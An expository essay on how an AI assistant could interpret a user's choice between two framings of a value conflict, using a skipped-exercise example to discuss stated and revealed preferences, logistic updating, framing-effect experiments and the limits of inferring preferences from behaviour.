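# Asking Users to Choose Between Two Framings of a Value Conflict: What the Answers Show About Stated and Revealed Preferences

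## What it means to ask a user to choose between two framings

A framing question is a prompt in which an AI assistant describes two ways of settling a value conflict and asks its user to pick one. A value conflict occurs when two things the user cares about favour different actions. Each description is a resolution framing, a short text that names an action, a reason or both. The assistant also keeps a user model, a stored and revisable record of the person's goals, values and circumstances, and uses it to decide when to remind, suggest or stay quiet. When a value conflict makes this record hard to apply, the assistant can ask the user, but it is hard to know what the user's pick is evidence of. Economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about what choices and answers show about a person's preferences.

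Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to exercise three times a week. They mostly manage it, but they skip sessions before work deadlines. Each skipped session is a lapse, an occasion when a user does not follow a stated goal. As the next deadline approaches, the assistant asks the user to choose between A, "work comes first until the deadline", and B, "keep the habit with shorter sessions". The user taps A. The assistant could conclude that the user wants no reminders this week, that they want none before any deadline, or that they value work above health. It could also conclude little from the choice, because the user was busy and A was listed first.

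### From a skipped session to a changed user model

In this design, the assistant detects the conflict, writes the two options, records the answer, changes the user model and acts on the change. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2022) outlines a similar process for support agents, in which noticing non-compliance leads to a conversation that may end in a revised user model.

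Conflicts can be hard to detect in conversation. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, tested 16 language models on implicit conflicts, where a user adds a requirement that clashes with an earlier one and gives no sign of revising it. For instance, a user asks for a trip with their wife and kids, then later adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Left to reply freely, the models pointed out the clash 19.79% of the time on average, and the best reached 31.67%. When told to sort messages into normal dialogue, explicit revision and implicit conflict, they still caught only 25% of the implicit conflicts on average. A small model trained for the task beat much larger general ones, so training may fix the weakness. The study tested clashes between requests within one task, though, and a clash between two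 values may never appear in a user's requests.

A lapse is easier to detect than to interpret, since a calendar and a step counter are enough to detect one. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, describe Tempo, a system that infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer use, and they argue that more data cannot always settle which goal lies behind an action. A person planning a move may want a stable home for their family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer fit in. Skipped gym sessions are just as ambiguous. The user may put work first, or their gym may close before they leave the office in deadline weeks, which would not be a value conflict. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), which describes an assistant that compares on-screen activity with the user's stated intention, assumes that detection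 will be imperfect and includes user correction among its design goals. For a framing question, allowing correction would mean adding at least a third button, "neither of these".

The assistant decides what the conflict is about before it writes the two options. A and B leave out morning sessions, walking to work, and making up missed sessions later. Whether these alternatives would satisfy the user depends on why they exercise. A walk might help someone who wants to sleep better but would be little use to someone training for a race. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes storing goals in a structured form, with a separate entry for the reason behind each goal. It also notes that links between goals can help an assistant distinguish the outcome a person wants from the method they currently use to reach it. Without something like this, an assistant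 has little to base the options on except the pattern of lapses.

Recording "the user puts work first" when the user chose A adds an inference to the answer. To be useful for checking later, the record would have to include the exact text of both options, their order on the screen, the date and what else was going on at the time.

Changing the user model then means choosing a scope, because one tap is compatible with an update that covers only this deadline, one that covers every deadline, and one that ranks work above health in general. *Deep Personalization* (2026) addresses a related risk by instructing the language model that compiles a desktop assistant's user model not to treat a recurring task as a preference and to keep important exceptions. Tempo treats corrections more firmly, carrying each user edit forward as a constraint on later inferences. In a week-long trial, 14 participants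 rated the accuracy of the goals it produced at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, but Sapkota and colleagues add that only a longer deployment could show whether those goals hold over months. Calculating how far a single answer should move an estimate requires knowing how often people without the preference would give the same answer, and the assistant may not have that number.

Finally, the assistant stops sending reminders until the deadline if the user chose A, or books sessions of, say, 20 minutes if the user chose B. Acting on the choice changes the evidence about whether it was right. If the reminders were helping, the user will skip more sessions without them, and the log will seem to confirm that A was right.

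### Actions, values and descriptions

Three different designs go under the heading of asking the user to choose, and they support different conclusions.

In a choice between two actions, the assistant asks something like "no sessions until the deadline, or three short ones?" *COMMET* (2025) uses this design for a household robot. When the robot finds that an object is missing, or that a person is in the space it needs, the system generates several options that would each solve the problem. A language model then predicts which one the user would prefer, based on five of their past cases. The model's instructions include a warning that preferences may vary with context. The user's answer to such a question is evidence of what they want done in similar circumstances, but it is little evidence of why they want it, so it is a poor guide for the assistant when the circumstances change.

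A user might be asked to choose between two named values, as in "What matters more to you this month, work or health?" The answer is evidence of how the user ranks the two in the abstract, or of how they like to see themselves, but no particular action follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes partial preferences, which rank options in one respect only, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. A client has partial preferences, for example, when they prefer one design for a building on cost and another on looks. Someone who says that health matters more has reported something about the weight of one respect, but they could consistently deny that a 20-minute run on Thursday is better than 20 more minutes on the slides.

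The third design offers two descriptions of the same action: "give yourself a break from training until the deadline" or "drop your training until the deadline". No sessions take place either way, so the user's choice cannot show which action they prefer. It may show which reason they accept for the action, or which wording they find less unpleasant, and an assistant could sensibly use that to set the tone of its messages. If people shown one description accept the break more often than people shown the other, that is a framing effect, meaning that the description changes what people choose while the options stay the same.

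The two options in the exercise question differ in action, value and tone all at once. A implies no sessions, while B implies short ones. A mentions work, while B mentions the habit. The tone differs because "comes first" ranks one thing above another, while "keep" implies there is something to lose. A user's choice alone therefore doesn't show why they made it. They might pick B because they want shorter sessions, or because they dislike telling a machine that work comes first. Another user might pick A to be honest about their priorities, even though they would have been happy with 20 minutes.

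### What kind of preference an answer expresses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that someone ranks one thing against another. A framing question is therefore a comparison question, in which the user rates one option against another instead of rating a single option by itself, as in an isolation question ("how much do you want to keep exercising this week?").

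A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, such as "I want to exercise three times a week." A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the choices a person makes when the consequences are real, such as skipping some of those exercise sessions.

The second idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices rather than mental states. He hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's 2008 lecture notes). When a consumer buys one bundle of goods but could have afforded another, the choice reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that the consumer not buy the second bundle on another day when they could afford the first. Economists have largely kept the mental side of preferences. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson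 and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference theory as a broad framework that contains several sharply different theories. The axiom is of limited help with the exercise user. Training in quiet weeks and skipping in deadline weeks need not be inconsistent, because an hour at the gym takes time from more urgent work when a deadline is near.

Behaviour can also misrepresent what a person wants. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five factors that can make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Passive choice alone can have a very large effect. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings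 plan six months after hire when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically. Leaving a week's calendar without a session is also a default, so it may not reflect what the person wants.

Timing matters even more for exercise. Beshears and colleagues work through a case in which an investment has a cost of 4 units when a person makes it and yields a benefit of 6 one period later. The person gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. When the cost and benefit both lie in the future, the plan is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and the person decides to go ahead. When the time comes to invest, the cost counts in full, so the plan is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and they don't. The person's tastes haven't changed, but they have two competing sets of revealed preferences. If the cost is a training session and the benefit is fitness, a framing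 question on Sunday evening could get the opposite answer to one asked at six o'clock on Thursday, when the session is due to start.

An endorsed preference is one a person stands by after reflection, whether or not they act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's account of a more demanding notion, "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, while calm and fully informed, and without errors of reasoning. It also says there seems to be no easy way to find out what these would be. An assistant can at least ask the user again after the deadline has passed and they have slept.

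The last category, constructed preferences, causes the most trouble. People form these preferences while answering instead of retrieving them from memory. Some researchers hold that people construct their total preferences when someone asks for them, and that the context and wording of the request help to shape the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw deciding in general this way. He wrote that "reasons do not come with previously assigned weights" and thought that a person assigns those weights in deciding. How much this matters depends on the values the user already had. If the user hasn't thought about deadlines, but reflection could lead to only one ranking, the question helps them find it. If several rankings would fit everything they care about, the question may help determine which one they choose. If they cannot compare work and health at all, they will still choose one of the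 options.

A choice between two framings is hard to classify as a stated or a revealed preference. Researchers who model consumer choice usually count a pick between hypothetical products as a stated preference, and by that convention tapping A is one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people's answers to questions about their preferences can be read as introspective reports or as behaviour, to be treated like any other choice. Tapping A is behaviour in a fairly strong sense, because the user chooses one set of words over another and, if they know that A silences the reminders, chooses that too. But the training decision is still hypothetical, because nobody has skipped Thursday's session yet. The tap may therefore reveal a preference about the assistant, for fewer reminders, while only stating one about training, and a user model that stores only "prefers A" doesn't record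 that difference.

### Testing whether an update is reliable

An update to the user model is reliable if the answer it is based on is stable, does not depend on the question's wording, and predicts what the user later does or, on reflection, endorses. No published study appears to have tested this kind of framing question against all three criteria, so most of the evidence comes from studies with similar designs.

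Stability is the easiest to check. The assistant would ask the exercise user the same question before a similar deadline and compare the answers. This measures test-retest reliability, the degree to which people give the same answer when asked again. A changed answer may reflect a new job or goal rather than noise, and people can repeat an answer just because they remember it. People may also show choice blindness, which means they don't notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice for the option they rejected. If a user would defend a recorded B as readily as the A they tapped, their answer gives the assistant very little worth storing.

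Counterbalancing varies the order and wording of the options so that their effects can be told apart from the user's preference. Option B is listed first half the time, and the short sessions are sometimes paired with the reason about work, as in "work comes first, so keep sessions short until the deadline". If the user keeps picking the same session length through these changes, the choice is about the sessions, but if they keep picking whichever option says "comes first", it is about the phrase. A user would notice four versions of the same question in a row, so the assistant has to spread them over several deadlines, which is slow, or compare answers across many users. Comparing across users shows the average effect of a wording, but not how much it affected this particular user.

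As a predictor, the answer belongs in the user model only if it improves on what the assistant would have forecast without asking. The log already shows that this user skips sessions before deadlines, so if they pick A and then skip, the answer was correct but added nothing. B is more informative here because it predicts behavior that the log would not lead the assistant to expect. The comparison must also exclude the effects of the assistant's own reaction to the answer, which is silence after A or bookings after B.

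Users can endorse a framing without acting on it. Suppose a user picks B, skips the short sessions anyway, and says a week later that B was right and they wish they had stuck to it. This contradicts the entry "will do short sessions before deadlines" but supports "wants help keeping the habit before deadlines". If the assistant writes only "prefers B", it is unclear which of the two it means.

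## What one choice can and cannot tell in theory

To decide how much a tap on A should change its estimate, the assistant needs a model of how a preference leads to an answer. The usual one is the logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. In this model, a person mostly picks the option they prefer, and does so more often as the preference gets stronger.

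### Updating on one answer

Suppose the exercise user has a settled preference about the coming deadline, and call it d. If they would rather drop their sessions (option A), d is +1. If they would rather keep short ones (option B), d is −1. The log-odds of picking A are the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and the model sets them to

log-odds of picking A = b·d + f

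The probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e^−(b·d + f)), where b is how strongly the preference affects the answer and f is the effect of the wording, which is positive when the text favours A. With b = 1.39 and neutral wording (f = 0), the user picks the option they prefer 80% of the time. These values are only illustrative, and a realistic f would have to come from experiments on wording.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the same formula for a person comparing two robot movements. The log-odds of choosing one movement over the other equal the difference in their rewards times a coefficient β, which describes how reliably the person picks the better one. So b mixes how much the user cares with how carefully they answer. Someone who cares a lot but taps without reading can have the same b as someone who cares slightly and reads every word, and we cannot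 tell them apart from answers to this one question.

The assistant then applies Bayes' rule and multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answer if d = +1 divided by its probability if d = −1. With even prior odds and neutral wording, a tap on A has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 to 0.20, so the assistant should be 80% confident that the user prefers A. But an assistant with a log full of skipped sessions wouldn't start from even odds. If it started at 90% for d = +1, or 9 to 1, a tap on B would lower the odds to 2.25 to 1, and it would still be 69% confident that the user prefers A.

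If the wording instead favours A, with f = 0.8, perhaps because "work comes first" sounds conscientious, a user who prefers A picks it 89.9% of the time, and a user who prefers B picks A 35.7% of the time. Starting again from even odds, a tap on A puts the probability that d = +1 at 0.899 / (0.899 + 0.357), or 72%. A tap on B puts the probability that d = −1 at 0.643 / (0.643 + 0.101), or 86%. The answer against the wording is stronger evidence because the user had to resist the wording's pull to give it. It is also rarer, since the assistant can expect A 63% of the time. If the assistant overlooks f, it assigns 80% to the preference each answer indicates, which is too confident after A and not confident enough after B.

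### Asking the same question again

Asking more questions averages out random slips but does not correct for biased wording. For a user who prefers the short sessions (d = −1) and a wording with f = 2, the log-odds of picking A are −1.39 + 2 = 0.61, so the user picks A 65% of the time. An assistant that treats f as zero adds 1.39 to its log-odds for d = +1 after each A and subtracts 1.39 after each B. Ten questions produce about 6.5 As and 3.5 Bs on average, which brings the assistant's log-odds to 4.1, or 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Individual runs vary, but As outnumber Bs in roughly three out of four. Another ten questions would, on average, make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

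If the assistant knew that f was 2, repeating the question would work. The assistant would add only 0.40 for each A and subtract 2.38 for each B, and the same average answers would leave it 99.7% confident that the user prefers B. But it cannot work out f from these answers. A user who prefers A and feels a small pull towards B (d = +1, f = −0.78) also picks A 65% of the time, so the assistant cannot tell the two users apart as long as the wording stays the same.

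Adding up the evidence also requires that the answers be independent given the user's preference, an assumption Jeon and colleagues state when they combine several pieces of feedback. Ten answers given on tired evenings are not independent, because tiredness influences all of them. If the user just repeats what they remember saying last time, ten answers provide about as much evidence as one.

Reversing the wording distinguishes the two users. If the original wording raises the log-odds of picking A by f and the reversed wording lowers them by f, the log-odds are b·d + f and b·d − f, which average to b·d. For the user above, they are 0.61 and −3.39, which average to −1.39.

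The assistant doesn't have to estimate f if it asks once in each wording. If the user picks A both times, the likelihood ratio is e^(b+f) × e^(b−f) = e^(2b), which is 16 to 1 in favour of d = +1 whatever f is. Two Bs give 16 to 1 the other way. If the user follows the wording both times, the ratio is 1 and the answers are no evidence about d. So the crude tally that failed on ten identical questions, plus 1.39 for each A and minus 1.39 for each B, gives the right total for balanced pairs. This still assumes that the user has the same preference on both occasions, which may not hold if the deadlines are two months apart.

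The pulls must also be equal and opposite, and Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, give a reason to doubt that they are. In one of their models, each option has a basic weight, framing an option (with a recommendation or a best-seller label, say) adds a boost specific to that option, and the chance of picking an option is its share of the total weight. Suppose A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 4, which again means an 80% preference for B, and framing adds 4 to either. Framing A makes the odds 5 to 4 for A, and framing B makes them 8 to 1 for B. Although the boosts are equal, the first frame shifts the log-odds by 1.61 and the second by only 0.69. The average log-odds are then −0.93 instead of −1.39, which still favours B but understates the preference. A larger mismatch can reverse the result. If one wording pulled towards A by 3 and the opposing wording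 had no effect, the average would be +0.11, and a balanced design would wrongly show a preference for A.

An assistant with many users can randomise the wording and ask each person once. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what such data can establish when there are two options and two frames. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% who opted in would have agreed under either policy, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. So among those unaffected by the default, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to share. The remaining 25% follow the default, and their preferences can't be known without further assumptions.

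Goldin and Reck need four assumptions for this. The frame must not change what people want, the frame each person sees must be random or close to it, people who would choose the same under both frames must be choosing what they prefer, and the frame must pull everyone in the same direction. The third assumption is the weak one for the exercise user. Goldin and Reck point out that it fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. Someone who is exhausted on Thursday, for example, may choose "no sessions" however the assistant phrases the question. Without the fourth assumption, most people can prefer one option while most choose the other under every frame observed.

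Even a good estimate for the population leaves individual behavior unclear. Cheung and Masatlioglu work through an invented data set in which two products appear under all four possible framings. The data show that 10% of people always choose the first product and 30% always choose the second. The other 60% respond to the framing, and more than one mixture of types fits their choices equally well.

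### How many answers a ranking takes

A user model might need to rank all ten of a user's values. Ten values have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If all are equally likely at the start, identifying the right one takes log₂(3,628,800) = 21.8 bits of information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, so the assistant needs at least 22 answers, even if the user never makes a mistake.

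At 80% reliability, errors leave −0.8·log₂(0.8) − 0.2·log₂(0.2) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so each answer carries at most 0.278 bits. A reliable ranking therefore needs at least 79 answers (21.8 / 0.278). At one question a week, that takes a year and a half, by which time the user may have changed jobs or had a child. Biased wording also reduces the information in each answer, even when the assistant knows the size of the bias. With f = 2 and even prior odds, each answer carries about half as much information as it would with neutral wording.

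These figures are lower bounds because they assume well-chosen questions and equally reliable answers to all of them. Under the logistic model, reliability falls towards 50% when two values matter about equally to the user, and these close comparisons settle the fine details of the order. Mistakes in them also do the least harm, and an assistant that only has to handle Thursday's session doesn't need the full ranking.

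Knowing how values correlate reduces the number of answers needed to identify a person's ranking. Suppose the assistant knew from earlier users that the ten values form five pairs, such as health and sleep, whose members are always adjacent in a person's ranking. Only 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 rankings would be possible. Identifying one of them takes 11.9 bits, which requires at least 12 error-free answers, or at least 43 answers at 80% reliability. Real correlations are looser and would save fewer answers, but some preference-learning systems for language models still use them.

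Ruling out some orders in advance reduces the number of questions needed, but it fails unusual users. If someone cares a great deal about health and very little about sleep, the assistant has already excluded their order, and no number of answers will correct the mistake. An assistant that treats the order as merely unlikely can still identify it, but needs more questions than it would have without the prior knowledge.

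A system can also learn more by choosing what kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues propose picking the type with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce the system's uncertainty most. In the simulated environments they tried, demonstrations worked best early on, when the system knew little, and comparisons worked best later, for fine-tuning. If this carries over, a framing question is better suited to refining a user model than to starting one. A demonstration also takes longer than answering a question, since the user has to work through a whole deadline to show how they handle one.

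### Weak will or a real priority for work

So far the assistant has been assumed to know that its user makes two kinds of mistakes, random slips and a pull from the wording. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy, π, is their behaviour across every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π.

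The observer is also assumed to know the agent's policy π perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Even then, many pairs of planner and reward function remain compatible with π. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, namely the planner that outputs π no matter what reward function it receives.

The exercise user trains in quiet weeks and skips before deadlines. Five explanations fit this equally well, and they call for very different assistants.

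| What the user values | How values turn into actions | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|
| Work above training before deadlines | They do what serves their values | No reminders before deadlines |
| Training, deadlines included | They give way when work feels urgent | Help with keeping the habit |
| Nothing | They act the same whatever they value | Nothing in particular |
| Whatever they do, at the moment they do it | They take the action with the most immediate value | Leaving everything as it is |
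| Anything except what they do | They take the action with the least immediate value | Getting them to act differently everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three "degenerate pairs" and write them as (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π). Here p_g is a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to every other. No sensible person would believe any of these pairs, but it is hard to explain why in terms of the behaviour alone.

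The assistant cannot rule out the degenerate pairs, contrived as they seem, by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so the complexity of π sets an approximate lower limit on how simple an explanation can be. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to π, so it sits very close to that limit. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so the assistant cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

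These results hold for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations like changing a sign are short. Someone could always devise a language that encodes the right answer as a single 0. The remaining step is to show that an explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it. They argue that such an explanation would need to specify how strong each bias is for each person and situation, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple method despite a very long search. The argument is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the reversed pair is a problem either way.

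For the exercise user, the first two rows matter most. If they really prefer to put work first before deadlines, reminders are a nuisance, but if they want to train and give way under pressure, an assistant that stays silent fails to help them when they want it. When both explanations predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour can't show which is more likely. The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the posterior odds equal the prior odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about this result, compares the explanations to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no data will change their relative probability. A physicist can use either theory, but the assistant has to decide whether to send a reminder, and the two explanations favour different decisions.

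A framing question does not solve the problem either, because the answer is one more piece of behaviour. Suppose the user picks B, "keep the habit with shorter sessions", and then skips the short sessions. They may value the habit and have a weak will, or they may value work and have picked the answer that sounds healthier. Each explanation fits both the answer and the skipped sessions if the assistant places no restrictions on what biases a user may have.

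### What the replies have to assume

The natural next step is to restrict which biases the model allows. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes a specific kind of weak will in its model. Its first example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A researcher using a model with only random errors would infer that this person likes smoking. In the paper's model, the value of a benefit delayed by t days is divided by 1 + k·t, where k sets the strength of the discounting. This produces the same switch as the investment example from Beshears and colleagues, in which a person plans to go ahead but doesn't when the time comes.

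The model includes two types of people who discount like this. Naive people do not foresee the switch, while sophisticated people do and will take a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop. Weak will and a real priority can therefore predict different behaviour. A user who books an exercise class with a cancellation fee ahead of a work deadline acts as if they expect to give in, which would be odd for someone who simply puts work first.

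In one test, the program observed a simulated agent that ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. It assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. So an assistant of this kind could conclude that a user who skips two sessions out of three still wants to train.

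But 59% is not much confidence, and it depends on the prior. It rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy behaviour less likely in the prior. They also had to specify the form of the discounting, the types of agent and the range of possible values in advance, even for a small grid with a handful of restaurants. When they showed 120 people similar routes, along with earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café, people also rated temptation as the best explanation. This supports the assumption as a description of how people judge one another, but it doesn't establish that those judgements are right. Models that divide a platform user into an impulsive and a reflective system rely on the same kind of assumption.

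*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) offers a more optimistic result. It analyses how an observer can use a person's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty to learn how they trade off two kinds of mistake. It finds that, under certain conditions, the observer can identify the trade-off exactly, even if the person decides suboptimally, and that greater uncertainty makes this easier. Something similar might work for a user who has to guess each evening whether they can spare 20 minutes. But the observer would need many such evenings, and the decision would have to come down to two kinds of mistake. The observer would then learn only the trade-off in that decision, which is far less than the person's values and biases as a whole.

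Jeon and colleagues, more broadly, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. When a person switches off a robot, for instance, they choose stopping over letting it carry on, which is evidence that they disliked what it was about to do. To learn from the choice, the system must know the options, have a rule that translates each one into outcomes, and assume that the person picks better outcomes more often, according to the logistic formula.

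Both requirements cause problems in the exercise case. The meaning of a skipped session depends on whether the alternative was an hour of work or an hour of sleep, and the log doesn't record which it was. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system can infer a worse reward when it gets an unstated set of options wrong. A framing question solves the first problem, because the assistant wrote both options, but the assistant can still translate the answer incorrectly. It may take "work comes first until the deadline" to mean no sessions at all, while the user takes it to mean no sessions that clash with meetings.

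The approach also draws conclusions from what people could have said but didn't. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water presumably doesn't want it to stand still, since they would have said that instead. This reasoning is weaker when the assistant supplies the words. The exercise user who taps A could compare it only with B, and the tap doesn't show that they would have put it that way themselves. A "neither of these" button adds one more thing they could have said.

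Jeon and colleagues use β to represent every departure from rationality, which treats the user's errors as random. Their model therefore doesn't fit a user who regularly underestimates how much they'll regret skipping. Jeon and colleagues warn that adaptation based on a wrong model of the person can do more harm than good. Their method gives an assistant a consistent way to combine taps, skips and corrections, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it starts by assuming an answer to it.

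Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must already share some, since we constantly judge each other's wishes and lapses and often agree. In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet. She may want the money and think her cards are good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different, and anyone who could inspect its steps and interpret them correctly would know which case it was.

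An assistant can't inspect its user's reasoning, but it can ask the user to explain it. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) use people's written reasons as additional evidence about the values behind a choice. This too requires an assumption, that the reasons people write down are the ones they acted on.

Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, complain that Armstrong and his co-author do not say what the normative assumptions should be. They consider letting users decide by asking them directly, which is roughly what a framing question does, but they find the old difficulties again. The answer depends on how the question presents the options and when the user gets it, and someone has to decide whether to use the latest answer or an average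 over the past week or year.

The exercise assistant could follow a rule that what the user says on Sunday evening outranks what they do on Thursday. If the user taps B and then skips a session, the assistant should treat the skipped session as a lapse and help. Under the opposite rule, it should treat the tap as wishful thinking and stay quiet. The log cannot show which rule is right. The assistant could also ask the user to choose the rule, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give that answer.

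## Experiments on how the wording of a choice changes the answer

The previous section used an invented number for the wording effect f. Experiments give a rough idea of its real size. In the best-known one, the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72%. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

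Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by proposing that people measure gains and losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. A square root crudely approximates this. Saving 200 people is then worth √200 = 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so people prefer the certain programme. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of √400 = 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of ⅔ × √600 = 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. An assistant also sets a reference point when it describes the same week as "keep two of your three sessions" or "lose one of your three sessions".

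In the logistic model, the change from 72% to 22% is a drop of 2.2 in log-odds. If the two wordings have equal and opposite effects, f is about 1.1, not far below the 1.39 used for a preference strong enough to settle 80% of answers. An f of 1.1 is probably too high for a typical question. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, pooled 51 studies with nearly 13,500 participants and found an effect of 0.437 standard deviations for risky choices, which converts to an f of about 0.4.

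Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the framing effect in the disease problem was one of the ten effects that replicated consistently. Results differed little between online and laboratory samples, or between the United States and other countries. A 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues, listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications under *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. The psychologist David Mandel objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions describe different outcomes. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, tested this objection by making the wording precise and still found the effect.

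Klein and colleagues also repeated a 1941 survey experiment that involves no gamble and so is closer to a framing question. In the original, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The replication found a larger gap. "Drop your training" and "give yourself a break from training" may differ in much the same way.

Some changes of wording have much smaller effects. Health campaigners have compared messages about the benefits of doing something with messages about the harm of not doing it, and meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen and by Nabi and colleagues found very small effects, most of them not statistically significant. Poor and Isaac (2023) found that describing a product favourably has less effect, or none, once people have tried it. A user who has already done a few 20-minute sessions may therefore care less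 about what the assistant calls them.

How much a question covers also affects the answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions on one page. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Overall, 73% chose both of these options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better one. An assistant that asks about one deadline at a time could likewise collect reasonable answers that add up to a year with hardly any exercise.

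Resolution framings usually offer different reasons as well as different descriptions of an outcome, as "work comes first" and "keep the habit" do. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same act differently under two descriptions if each brings out a different reason. His example is Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. A user whose answer changes with the wording may therefore be responding to a different reason rather than making a mistake, but the assistant still has to decide which answer to store.

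### Choosing, pricing and matching

People can also contradict themselves when the description stays the same and only the type of question changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets of roughly equal expected value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large one. Participants first chose between the bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 participants, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet.

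This is a preference reversal, in which people favour one option when they compare the two but value the other more highly when they judge each alone. A common explanation is that people setting a price focus more on the amount they could win because both are amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect was an artefact of the psychologists' methods, but they found it again with real payments. So if an assistant asks its user to rate "short sessions" and "no sessions" out of ten, the ratings may not match the user's choice between them.

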